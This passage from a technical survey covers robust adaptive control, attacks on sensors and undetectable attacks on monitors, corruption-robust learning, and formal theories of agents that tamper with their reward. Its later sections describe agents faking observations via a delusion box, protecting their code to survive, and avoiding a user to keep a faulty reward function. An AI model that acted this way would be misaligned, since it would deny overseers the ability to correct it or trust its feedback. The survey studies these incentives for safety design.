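The alternative is to leave the adjustment rule alone and make the command persistently exciting. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1986 theorem by Narendra and Annaswamy that says how much excitation is enough. Let $\varepsilon_0$ measure how strongly the reference model's signals vary in the least excited direction, and let $v_{\max}$ be the largest disturbance. All signals stay bounded if

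$$\varepsilon_0 > k_0 v_{\max}$$

where $k_0$ depends on the reference model. For a first-order model with decay rate $a$, it works out at $1/a$, so the excitation has to exceed $v_{\max}/a$. This is also the minimum width of the dead zone above. In both cases the designer is making sure that the disturbance cannot pass for useful information about the parameters.

Narendra and Annaswamy also showed that, for a class of systems and disturbances, some reference signals lead to unbounded drift. For unmodeled dynamics, the corresponding result by Anderson and colleagues holds only locally, near a solution that already behaves well. Excitation also makes the output less steady, as already described.

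### Disturbances that the controller causes

So far the disturbance has had a limit that does not depend on the controller. Unmodeled dynamics break this condition, because a larger control signal produces a larger unmodeled response. Annaswamy and Fradkov call robustness to unmodeled dynamics considerably more challenging than robustness to bounded disturbances.

Normalisation restores a fixed limit by measuring the unmodeled response relative to the signals that cause it. The controller keeps a fading record $q$ of its recent inputs and outputs and divides the adjustment by it:

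$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\delta q + u^2 + y^2, \qquad n^2 = 1 + q, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -g\,\frac{e\,w}{n^2}$$

Suppose the neglected part of the plant is a lag $\eta = \frac{\mu}{s+p}\,u$ that starts from rest. Its output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac{|\eta|}{n} \leq \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2p - \delta}}$$

However large $u$ becomes, the ratio stays below a fixed number. The designer can then add projection or leakage, as for a bounded disturbance. Praly (1984), in *Robust Model Reference Adaptive Controllers, Part I*, combined normalisation with projection and proved that all signals stay bounded from any starting point. To use his method, the designer has to know the order of some controller that would stabilise the plant and a bounded set containing that controller's coefficients. The inequality also shows why normalisation usually needs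 some knowledge of the neglected dynamics. The record must fade slowly enough that $\delta$ is less than $2p$.

Normalisation slows learning most when the signals are largest, which has both a benefit and a drawback in the scalar example. With no disturbance and a start far from the target, at $x = 100$ and $k = 0$, the original rule raises the gain almost instantly and leaves it at 101, far above the limit of 19. A simplified normalised rule, $dk/dt = x^2/(1+x^2)$, leaves the gain at only 4.2. But because this rule can raise the gain by at most 1 per second, the state first climbs to 165.

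Even with a fixed ratio, the loop has to avoid feeding on itself. Return to the leakage rule and add a disturbance $\eta$ that may depend on the controller's own push in any way, as long as it never exceeds a fraction $\mu$ of that push:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - kx + \eta + d, \qquad |\eta| \leq \mu k|x|$$

At worst, $\eta$ weakens every push by the factor $1 - \mu$. The same proof works if we change the Lyapunov function to

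$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mu)\left(k - \frac{2}{1-\mu}\right)^2$$

and the long-run limit on the state becomes

$$x^2 \leq \frac{D^2}{\sigma} + \frac{4}{1-\mu}$$

The second term is 4 when $\mu = 0$, 8 when $\mu = 0.5$, and 400 when $\mu = 0.99$. When $\mu = 1$, the disturbance can cancel every push, and there is no bound.

This is an example of the small-gain idea. In general, suppose that a disturbance of size $v$ produces signals no larger than $c_0 + cv$, and that signals of size $S$ produce a disturbance no larger than $\mu S + D$. Putting the two together gives

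$$S \leq \frac{c_0 + cD}{1 - c\mu} \qquad \text{if } c\mu < 1$$

The disturbance may therefore depend on the controller's actions, provided that a signal comes back smaller after each trip round the loop. The inequality limits only the strength of this dependence, whatever its cause. But the scalar proof assumes that the controller measures $x$ correctly. If $\eta$ corrupted the sensor instead, a small reading would no longer imply a small $x$.

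### A representative theorem

*A Robust Direct Adaptive Controller* (1986), by Ioannou and Tsakalis, combines these ideas in a theorem for linear plants. In the usual notation, such a plant is

$$y = \left[G_0(s)\bigl(1 + \mu\Delta_m(s)\bigr) + \mu\Delta_a(s)\right]u$$

where $G_0$ is the part that the designer models, $\Delta_m$ and $\Delta_a$ are the multiplicative and additive parts left out, and $\mu$ sets their size. The theorem assumes that $G_0$ has stable zeros and that the designer knows its order and relative degree. The complete plant may violate all of this. It may have unstable zeros, and nobody has to know its order.

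The remaining condition is that the unmodeled dynamics are sufficiently small at low frequencies. All signals in the loop then stay bounded from any bounded starting condition, and the tracking error eventually becomes small. If there are no unmodeled dynamics, the error goes to zero. This result recovers most of the 1980 guarantee for plants that do not quite fit the model, and it is not restricted to a limited region of starting points, as Ioannou and Kokotovic's earlier result was.

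*Robust adaptive control* (1991) modified the normalising signal so that the designer no longer has to know how quickly the unmodeled response dies out. It also states how the error scales: it is "of the order of the modelling error in the mean". For controllers with leakage, and with a bounded outside disturbance as well, bounds of this kind typically have the form

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^2\,dt \;\leq\; c\,(\mu^2 + D^2 + \sigma) + \frac{C}{T}$$

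where $c$ and $C$ do not depend on the length $T$ of the run. Halving both the modelling error and the disturbance cuts their contribution to a quarter. With projection in place of leakage, the term in $\sigma$ disappears.

A bound on an average allows bursts. If the right-hand side is 0.01, then over 1,000 seconds the error could be zero for 990 seconds and 1 for the other 10. The theorem also does not give a value for "sufficiently small" for a particular plant, because the threshold and the constants depend on the plant, which the designer does not know. A designer can use the theorem as a reason to choose this type of controller, but not to certify a particular aircraft.

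Every real actuator has a limit on its output, which weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a plant obeys $dx/dt = x + u$ and its actuator can push no harder than 1. Once $x$ exceeds 1, no controller can bring it back. Accordingly, Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*, prove boundedness from every starting point when the input is unlimited, but only from starting points within a bounded region when it is limited.

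### Practice, and the dispute over L1 control

Adaptive controllers were already working in industry while theorists argued about the Rohrs counterexamples. Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985), in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*, attribute this success largely to slow sampling. A controller that takes measurements and acts only at long intervals does little to excite the fast dynamics left out of its model. Slow sampling is not an option where the controller has to be fast, as in an unstable aircraft.

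Michael Athans, another co-author of the Rohrs counterexamples, remained sceptical long after the robustness theorems appeared. In *New Results in Robust Adaptive Control*, he, Fekri and Pascoal wrote that "the solution to the adaptive control problem is still not available". They wanted designs that perform well despite both unmodeled dynamics and uncertain parameters, and boundedness alone does not guarantee good performance.

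Poor performance early in adaptation led to the best-known dispute of the following decades. Fast adaptation shortens this phase but can excite the neglected dynamics. In the 2000s Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan developed L1 adaptive control to get fast adaptation without fast control signals. It estimates the unknown forces very quickly but passes the estimate through a low-pass filter before it reaches the actuator.

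In 2010 NASA flew an L1 controller on a small-scale model of an airliner, including tests in which engineers artificially reduced the aircraft's stability. Boeing had earlier flight-tested a more traditional adaptive autopilot on guided bombs. These flights show that the controllers can cope with sudden changes in a real vehicle. They are weak evidence about drift, because a bomb flies for a minute or so and the drift in the example takes 53 hours to do harm. The X-15's MH-96 also had a long run of successful flights before the fatal crash.

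Critics of L1 control, including Ioannou, Annaswamy and Narendra, objected that the filter sacrifices tracking accuracy and that very high adaptation gains cause numerical trouble. Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley went further and argued that the method amounts to ordinary linear control. A simple version shows what they meant. Let the plant be

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u + f$$

where $f$ collects everything unknown. If the estimator is fast enough, its estimate is practically equal to $f$, which is $dx/dt + x - u$. The controller sends the negative of this estimate through a filter with bandwidth $\omega$:

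$$\frac{du}{dt} + \omega u = -\omega\left(\frac{dx}{dt} + x - u\right)$$

The terms in $u$ cancel on the two sides, and integrating what remains gives, up to a constant,

$$u = -\omega x - \omega\int x\,dt$$

This is a proportional-integral controller with fixed gains, the same type used in ordinary cruise control. More elaborate L1 designs keep some nonlinear adaptation, so the calculation does not settle the dispute for all of them. To the extent that a controller behaves like a fixed linear one, engineers can check its margins with standard methods, which is a practical advantage. But a successful flight test is then poor evidence that a controller with freely adapting parameters would be safe.

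### A small error without known bounds

The classical fixes leave the designer to choose between a dead zone, which needs a known limit on the disturbance, and leakage, which can do without one but leaves an error of unknown size. Vernade and colleagues name deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression as a recent advance. Woodslane's catalogue entry for *Robust Adaptive Control*, a later book on the method, says it solves a problem that had been open for 40 years.

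The method is the one that Karafyllis and Krstic introduced in 2023. It has a single adapting quantity $z$, and the controller's gain increases with $e^z$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Gamma e^{-z}\max(V(x) - r,\, 0)$$

$V$ measures the distance from the target, $\Gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation, and the designer chooses $r$. Writing $K = e^z$ turns the rule into

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \Gamma\max(V(x) - r,\, 0)$$

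which is the rule of the scalar example with a dead zone. The controller also pushes disproportionately hard when the state is large, a technique called nonlinear damping.

Karafyllis and Krstic proved that the state and the gain stay bounded and that $V$ ends up no larger than $r$. The disturbance must be bounded, but the designer does not need to know its bound or any bound on the unknown parameters. The scalar example shows why this is possible. A tracking controller with ideal parameters still has an error of up to $D/a$, which adaptation cannot remove. But a controller that can keep raising its gain can push the error below any chosen level, and the gain stops rising once the error is inside the dead zone.

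The guarantee covers only plants whose disturbances and unknown terms enter through the same channel as the control, so the control could cancel them exactly if they were known. This excludes the lag in the scalar example, where raising the gain to reduce the error can make the loop fail. Reaching an error of 0.01 against a constant disturbance of 0.1 takes a gain of 11, which is safe. Against a disturbance of 0.3 it takes a gain of 31, and the loop fails before the gain gets that high. The gain also never decreases, so one long period of large disturbances can leave it high permanently.

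*Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (2026) extends the method to chains of subsystems in which the control acts directly only on the last one and the controller measures only part of the state. It again proves that $z$ stays bounded. The bound depends on the starting state, the disturbances, the unknown parameters and the smallest value of the coefficients that link each subsystem to the next. It includes the reciprocal of that smallest value, so it grows as the value shrinks. The designer can run the controller without knowing any of these quantities, but would need limits on all of them to calculate in advance how large the gain could become.

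## Control and learning with dishonest sensors, from 2009

The robustness theorems of the 1980s assume that the disturbance is bounded, either absolutely or relative to the controller's own signals, and that the controller measures its error correctly. An attacker can violate both assumptions. In January 2000 someone hacked into the sewage controls of Maroochy Shire, Australia, and flooded a hotel's grounds, a park and a river with a million litres of sewage. By 2009 control theorists were studying such attacks. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) cites a 2009 conference paper on replay attacks, which feed the controller old recordings in place of live readings.

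Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, assume that the attacker controls only a limited number of sensors but can make those sensors report any value.

### Recovering the state from partly corrupted sensors

Their basic model, without noise, is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t, \qquad y_t = Mx_t + e_t$$

The state $x_t$ consists of $n$ numbers that describe the plant, and $y_t$ contains the readings of $p$ sensors. The controller knows $A$ and $M$. The attack $e_t$ is zero for honest sensors and arbitrary for corrupted ones. At most $q$ sensors are corrupted, and the controller does not know which. The corrupted sensors are assumed to stay the same throughout, because capturing a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.

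Suppose that a car has three speed sensors and is really travelling at 98 km/h. The controller assumes that at most one sensor is corrupted, and looks for a speed that fits this assumption:

| Case | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Controller's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupted | 98 | 98 | 130 | 98, which is right |
| Two corrupted, in agreement | 98 | 130 | 130 | 130, which is wrong |
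| Two corrupted, in disagreement | 98 | 110 | 130 | None, because every speed requires two corrupted sensors |

In the second case the controller gets the wrong answer and cannot detect the error, because the readings are exactly what one corrupted sensor would produce if the true value were 130. Allowing for two corrupted sensors would not help, because both 98 and 130 would then fit the readings.

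The two sensors can agree on a wrong value without being coordinated. If both measure wheel speed on the same worn tyres, they will both read 100 and outvote a satellite receiver that correctly reads 98. But redundancy does help when faults are independent. A single sensor with a constant offset made the gain of the earlier scalar controller drift forever, and two good sensors would have outvoted the faulty one.

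The general condition concerns pairs of states that the controller might confuse. Let $z$ be the difference between two possible starting states. The controller can recover the true state after $T$ steps, whatever the attacker does, exactly when every nonzero $z$ satisfies

$$\bigl|\{\, i : (MA^t z)_i \neq 0 \text{ for some } t < T \,\}\bigr| > 2q$$

The left side counts the sensors whose honest readings would differ between the two states. If only $2q$ sensors differ, they can be split into two groups of $q$. Corrupting one group in the first state can produce the same readings as corrupting the other group in the second, so no method can tell the two states apart. If more than $2q$ differ, this is impossible, because corrupting $q$ sensors in each state can account for at most $2q$ differences.

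With $p$ sensors the count cannot exceed $p$, so $q$ must be less than half of $p$. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems reach this limit, and that collecting more than $n$ steps of data does not raise it. Some systems tolerate fewer corrupted sensors. For example, if a car has two position sensors and a speedometer, two starting positions at the same speed differ on only two of the three sensors. If the position sensors disagree, the speedometer reading doesn't show which is right. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives the condition in another form, that the sensors left after removing any $2q$ must still determine the state.

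Finding the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the data is computationally hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues therefore minimised the total size of the discrepancies instead of their number, which is much easier. In simulations of a small power grid with 35 sensors, their method recovered the state in every run with up to four corrupted sensors, and in more than 90% of runs with up to twelve. They chose the corrupted sensors at random but always excluded the one that measured a generator's rotor angle, because the others cannot determine the state without it. By their own condition, this grid cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor unless the operator trusts the rotor-angle sensor.

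A better controller cannot get round the limit. They proved that if any controller brings the state to zero fast enough despite attacks on any $q$ sensors, then it must also be possible to recover the state from the readings. (The speed matters because a plant that settles by itself needs no sensors.)

### What no monitor can detect

An operator may settle for detecting an attack without recovering the true state. A monitor does this by comparing the sensor readings with a model's predictions. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) showed that monitors that follow the plant over time are much harder to evade than monitors that check each set of readings separately.

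But if an adversary knows the model of the plant and can influence both the actions and the measurements, it can do harm that no monitor can detect. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call such attacks provably undetectable. They say researchers in the field commonly assume that an adversary can alter the sensors or the actuators, but not both.

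Test signals can expose a replay attack because the recorded sensor readings do not respond to them. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that test signals do not help the monitor against an adversary who knows the plant and its full state. This is the worst case, and the monitor may well detect an adversary with a poor model of the plant.

### When the controller has to learn the plant

The voting argument also relies on knowing what each sensor measures. An adaptive controller may have to learn this from data, and the data may be corrupt. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) studied a controller that learns from records, some in protected storage and the rest open to tampering.

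Suppose two records of a car's speed agree and a third is always 10% higher. An engineer who knows that all three sensors measure speed in km/h can reject the third. A learner without that knowledge cannot rule out that the third sensor is correctly measuring something else that is always 10% larger. Shinohara and colleagues proved that, in general, a tampered dataset can be identical to an honest dataset from a different plant. Knowing that only a few records are corrupt does not help, although it was enough when the model was known.

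A controller designed from the protected records alone can therefore guarantee as much in the worst case as one designed from all the records. If a quantity's records are unprotected, no one can use the data to certify that the quantity will stay within safe limits.

Shinohara and colleagues propose a remedy that starts with the protected records and adds a small random signal to the input until the live data are persistently exciting. The controller then learns how the unprotected sensors relate to the protected ones and uses this to reconstruct the original records. The method requires that the protected sensors determine the state and that all live measurements are honest.

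### A budget for corruption

Learning theorists more often limit the total amount of corruption. The simplest setting is a bandit problem, in which the learner picks one action in each round and sees only that action's reward. The learner's regret is the reward it lost by not always playing the best single action.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, had click fraud in mind. A program that repeatedly triggers an advertisement without clicking on it can make the advertisement look unpopular and so boost a competitor. If $r_t(a)$ is the honest reward of action $a$ in round $t$ and $\tilde r_t(a)$ the altered one, they define the total corruption over $T$ rounds as

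$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)|$$

Standard algorithms are easy to fool because they try every action a few times and then drop those that look worst. In a run of $T$ rounds, an adversary can make such an algorithm drop the best action for good by corrupting a number of early rounds that grows only with $\log T$, so lengthening the run from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles that number. The learner then resembles the commuter who never tries the back road, except that false data caused the learner's mistake.

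Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the learner, some of which make decisions only in a small random fraction of rounds. A copy that is active in one round out of $C$ receives only about one unit of corruption on average, because the adversary has to choose the corruption before which copy will act is drawn at random. The regret grows in proportion to $C$, and they proved that an algorithm near-optimal on honest data cannot avoid this.

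Wei, Dann and Zimmert's *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended the approach to reinforcement learning, where an adversary can corrupt both the rewards and the way one state leads to the next. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the learner's regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{T} + C$, which is the best possible order. The learner does not need to know $C$, because it runs several algorithms designed for different guesses of its value.

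These results differ in how they measure regret. Lykouris and colleagues use the altered rewards, which makes sense when the alteration is a real change, as when building work next door makes a restaurant less pleasant. Wei and colleagues use the honest rewards, which matter when the feedback is false. The two measures can differ by up to $2C$, so if $C$ is large, a learner whose regret is small on the rewards it recorded may still have large regret on the honest ones.

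### Corruption in every round

An adversary who sees the learner's action before choosing the corruption is more dangerous than one who must choose it beforehand. Many algorithms correct for rarely chosen actions by giving their rewards extra weight, so a reward from an action chosen 1% of the time is multiplied by 100. The adversary can save its corruption budget for the rounds when those actions are chosen.

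Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, give a current bound for this case. Each of $K$ actions is described by $d$ numbers, and its honest reward, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, is a weighted sum of them. The adversary sees both the action and its honest reward, and the learner knows $C$, which now counts only the corruption of the rewards it observes. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret in honest rewards is at most of order

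$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$$

An earlier lower bound shows that the $dC$ term is unavoidable. The following table gives the bound per round for $d = 10$ and $K = 100$. It leaves out the constants and the remaining logarithmic factors, so only the pattern matters:

| Corruption | One million rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 100 in total | 0.008 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 in every round | 0.11 | 0.10 |
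| 0.1 in every round | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A fixed total amount of corruption becomes negligible as the run gets longer. But if corruption averages $\varepsilon$ per round, then $C = \varepsilon T$, and the bound per round never falls below $d\varepsilon$, however long the run. In the last row, the permitted loss is half the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is nearly useless.

The loss is real, not a weakness of the proof: *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) constructs a case in which a small corruption in every round hides which action is best. The same idea works with two advertisements whose click rates are 50% and 52%. Moving each reported rate almost one percentage point towards the other can leave a difference of 0.025 points. Over a million rounds, chance alone makes the two measured rates differ by about 0.1 points, so the learner cannot tell which advertisement is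 better. The total corruption is about 9,900, and a learner that guesses loses about 10,000 clicks on average.

Not knowing $C$ makes the problem harder if the adversary sees the actions. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proves that if an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most $R$ on uncorrupted data, a total corruption of $2R$ can be enough to make its regret grow in proportion to $T$. With a guarantee of 10,000 over a million rounds, that is an average corruption of 0.02 per round. An efficient learner seldom tries the action that looks worse, so the adversary needs little corruption to falsify the few results that could correct the learner.

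Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) shows that, given enough episodes, some problem forces any algorithm, even one that knows $C$, to lose at least $(H-2)(d-1)C/64$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $d$ is the dimension of the problem. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) point out that the standard bounds grow in proportion to the number of episodes when even one state or step in every episode is fully adversarial.

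They avoid this when the adversary controls what happens next at only a few fixed steps. The regret then grows with the square root of the number of episodes. But even when those steps are consecutive, each additional one multiplies their regret bound by $\sqrt{SA}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With 100 states and four actions, that is a factor of 20. The learner in this model observes its real losses, so the result does not cover false reports.

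### An adversary outside the loop

Every useful guarantee here depends on something the adversary cannot corrupt. When the plant is known, this is a majority of the sensors, and with stored data it is the protected records. The bandit results hold even if any single reward may be false, but only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the length of the run.

The adversary is also separate from the controller. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) assumes that the actuators are honest and that the adversary has no access to the control policy. Even the adversary in Di and Gu, who sees every action, does not choose the actions, whereas an agent that corrupts its own feedback does. The agent's actions may influence both the plant and the measurements, and detection has a proven limit when both can be influenced.

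This changes what a corruption budget means. Suppose action A yields 0.6 and the channel reports it correctly, while action B yields 0.2 but interferes with the channel so that it reports 0.9. A learner that trusts the reports will settle on B and lose 0.4 in every round. By Di and Gu's measure, the corruption is 0.7 per round if the learner plays B and zero if it plays A. The total therefore depends on the learner's policy, and nobody can fix a small $C$ in advance without first ensuring that the learner will seldom play B.

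The small-gain condition covers this kind of dependence only if the dependence is weak enough. In this example, each false report makes the learner more likely to play B again, which produces more false reports. In corrupted-reward decision processes, the error in the reward depends on the state the agent visits, so they describe this dependence directly.

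## Theories of agents that tamper with their reward, from 2011

Formal models of agents that corrupt their own feedback and can predict what they will gain from it first appeared in 2011. Much of the later work has been a search for designs that remove the reason to tamper.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave idealised agents a device that they called a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$ and the agent chooses the program $d_t$, the agent receives

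$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each one by its prior probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it, but it shows where a goal leads when the agent plans perfectly. Ring and Orseau compared four goals:

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
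|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward signal | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that satisfy a goal | Writes those observations |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Writes a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use |

The agent does not know at first whether the box exists. Suppose that a reinforcement learner gives this a probability $P$, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If it tries to use the box, it can expect a reward of at least $P$ per step. If it works honestly, it can expect at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, where $\bar r$ is its honest reward in a world that has a box. It therefore uses the box no later than when

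$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, this happens when the agent's probability that the box exists reaches two-thirds. This estimate favours honest work as much as possible, because it assumes honest work earns the maximum reward if there is no box.

The goal-seeker is quicker to cheat. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal, so if reaching the goal takes ten honest steps or two faked observations, a 1 in 256 chance that faking works is enough to make it worthwhile. The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from the box, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. But its utility doesn't include completing a task, so it is little help to a designer who wants work done.

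An agent with a permanently perfect reward may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case, where the only possible replacement is a program that earns nothing, the reinforcement learner's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to survive. The box guarantees its reward for as long as its code is intact, so the agent only has to protect its code. It can use the box to falsify only its reward and keep an accurate view of everything else, including threats.

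### When the reward is wrong in some states

Few real agents have complete control over their observations. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, described a more general situation, in which the reward is accurate in some states of the world and wrong in others. They added a corruption function $C_s$ to the standard model of reinforcement learning. If the true reward in state $s$ is $\dot R(s)$, the agent observes

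$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

One of their examples is a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. In the shower, $C_s$ turns any true reward into an observed reward of 1, while in the kitchen it changes nothing. The model also covers reward hacking that involves no tampering, because the observed reward exceeded the true one for the boat that circled the lagoon too.

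Everitt and colleagues first proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes to keep the observations the same. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. In one world the shower is really worth 0 and the kitchen 1, and in the mirror image these values are swapped. If the robot spends a fraction $p$ of its time in the kitchen, its regret per step is $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second. At least one of these is one half or more, and the robot cannot learn which world it is in because its observations are the same in both.

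The theory therefore needs some assumption about the corruption. A control engineer would probably start by assuming a small bound on the difference between the true and observed rewards. Everitt and colleagues considered this assumption but rejected it because all their examples violate it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the difference is bounded, but only by the full range of rewards.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not prevent large losses either. Suppose that an agent can move freely among ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and that at most two of the states are corrupt. The state that appears to be worth 1 may really be worth 0.1, and the state that appears to be worth 0.1 may really be worth 1. An agent that maximises observed reward then gets 0.9 less than it could on every step.

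A more sophisticated agent might try to maximise true reward and treat observed reward only as evidence, but in the worst case it does no better. After visiting all ten states, it settles on the one its prior beliefs favour, and in some permitted world that state has a true reward of 0.1 while another has 1. Revisiting a state does not help because the observed reward is the same each time.

Optimising less hard helps. In quantilisation, the agent chooses at random among the better options instead of taking the best one. If it picks among the five states with the highest observed rewards, its average true reward in the example is 0.62 instead of 0.1. However, if no rewards were corrupted, it would earn 0.8 instead of 1. The method works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

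### Feedback about one state from another

The agents above learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, so if the state corrupts the sensor, nothing contradicts the false reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered decoupled feedback, where an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. A robot might read about showers while standing in the kitchen, or a person might evaluate a situation that the robot is not in.

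Take two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and suppose that at most one of them corrupts the feedback the agent receives there. The agent could observe the following:

| Feedback | Received in state 1 | Received in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | The rewards are (0, 1) | The rewards are (0, 1) | (0, 1) only |

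With ordinary feedback, either reading could be the false one. With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

The agent can learn every state's true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest possible number of corrupt states. The second condition relies on the same majority vote as secure state estimation. The proof has the agent move at random until it has seen everything. For 100 states, four actions and an expected travel time of at most five steps between any two states, the proof's upper bound on the learning time is about 21 trillion steps, so it shows little more than that learning is possible.

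The theorem assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it does not cover an agent that permanently changes its supervisor's mind. It also assumes that most states leave the feedback intact. This second assumption fails if the supervisor has a consistent bias, because the supervisor would give the same wrong answer everywhere and all the votes would be for that answer.

### Tracing the incentive to tamper

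These results concern what an agent can learn. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues asked what an agent has a reason to influence. They used causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with separate kinds of node for the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can affect another.

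The agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. A designer can therefore rule out an incentive by showing that no such chain exists. Finding a chain does not prove that there is an incentive, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

A standard reinforcement learner's actions can affect its reward in three ways. The designer intends them to affect it by changing the state of the world. The agent can also tamper with the reward function itself, for example by rewriting its code or by influencing the people who update it. Finally, the agent can affect the function's inputs, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS bug.

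The main remedy for the first kind of tampering is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at time $t$. At time $k$, a standard agent and a current-function agent maximise, respectively,

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

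Suppose ten steps remain and honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step. The agent could instead spend one step changing its reward function to return 1 forever, and then do nothing. A standard agent makes the change because it expects a total reward of 9 instead of 6. A current-function agent keeps working because it judges the idle future by the function it has now, which gives idleness 0.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter say that with a clear design principle, we don't have to guess which agents are safe. This aim would be familiar to a control theorist. But the principle doesn't specify what the agent expects to happen after someone changes its reward function, which makes a large difference.

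In a small grid world used as an illustration, the agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also alter the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. The table's last column shows the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks.

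| Agent | Behaviour | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects everything | $-1$ |
| Current-function, expects its later actions to follow any new function | Avoids the user and collects rocks | $-2$ |
| Current-function, plans as if its present function will guide all later actions | Does not avoid the user, and collects the diamond | $1$ |

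The second agent has no incentive to inflate its reward, but it protects a faulty reward function from correction. The third has no incentive to seek or avoid changes to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest that existing algorithms may already differ in this way. Q-learning values an action as if the best known actions will follow it, so it may resemble the third agent. Some versions of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent will actually do next, may resemble the second.

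Even the third agent is safe only under the further assumptions that its reward function depends only on the state of the world and does not itself affect that state. If the function did affect the state, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate with them.

Another approach lets the agent plan for corrections by treating the intended reward function as an unknown fact, which it learns about from what the user does. The agent cannot change this fact, so its only remaining incentive is to learn more about it. This is usually welcome, though the agent might go as far as interrogating the user by force. The designer must also specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

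### False inputs to a sound reward function

Judging the future by the current reward function does not protect against false inputs, because that function would also give the full reward to a car whose GPS falsely shows that it has arrived. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed an answer to the delusion box, which was to calculate the reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from its latest observation. A car that knows it has exploited a GPS bug would then get no reward for arriving, because it knows it is not there.

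The approach requires the agent to have an accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair defence, but reading the model is a harder problem. The designer of a reward function that takes beliefs as its input has to identify which part of the agent's internal state stands for "at the destination", and further training can change how the agent represents it.

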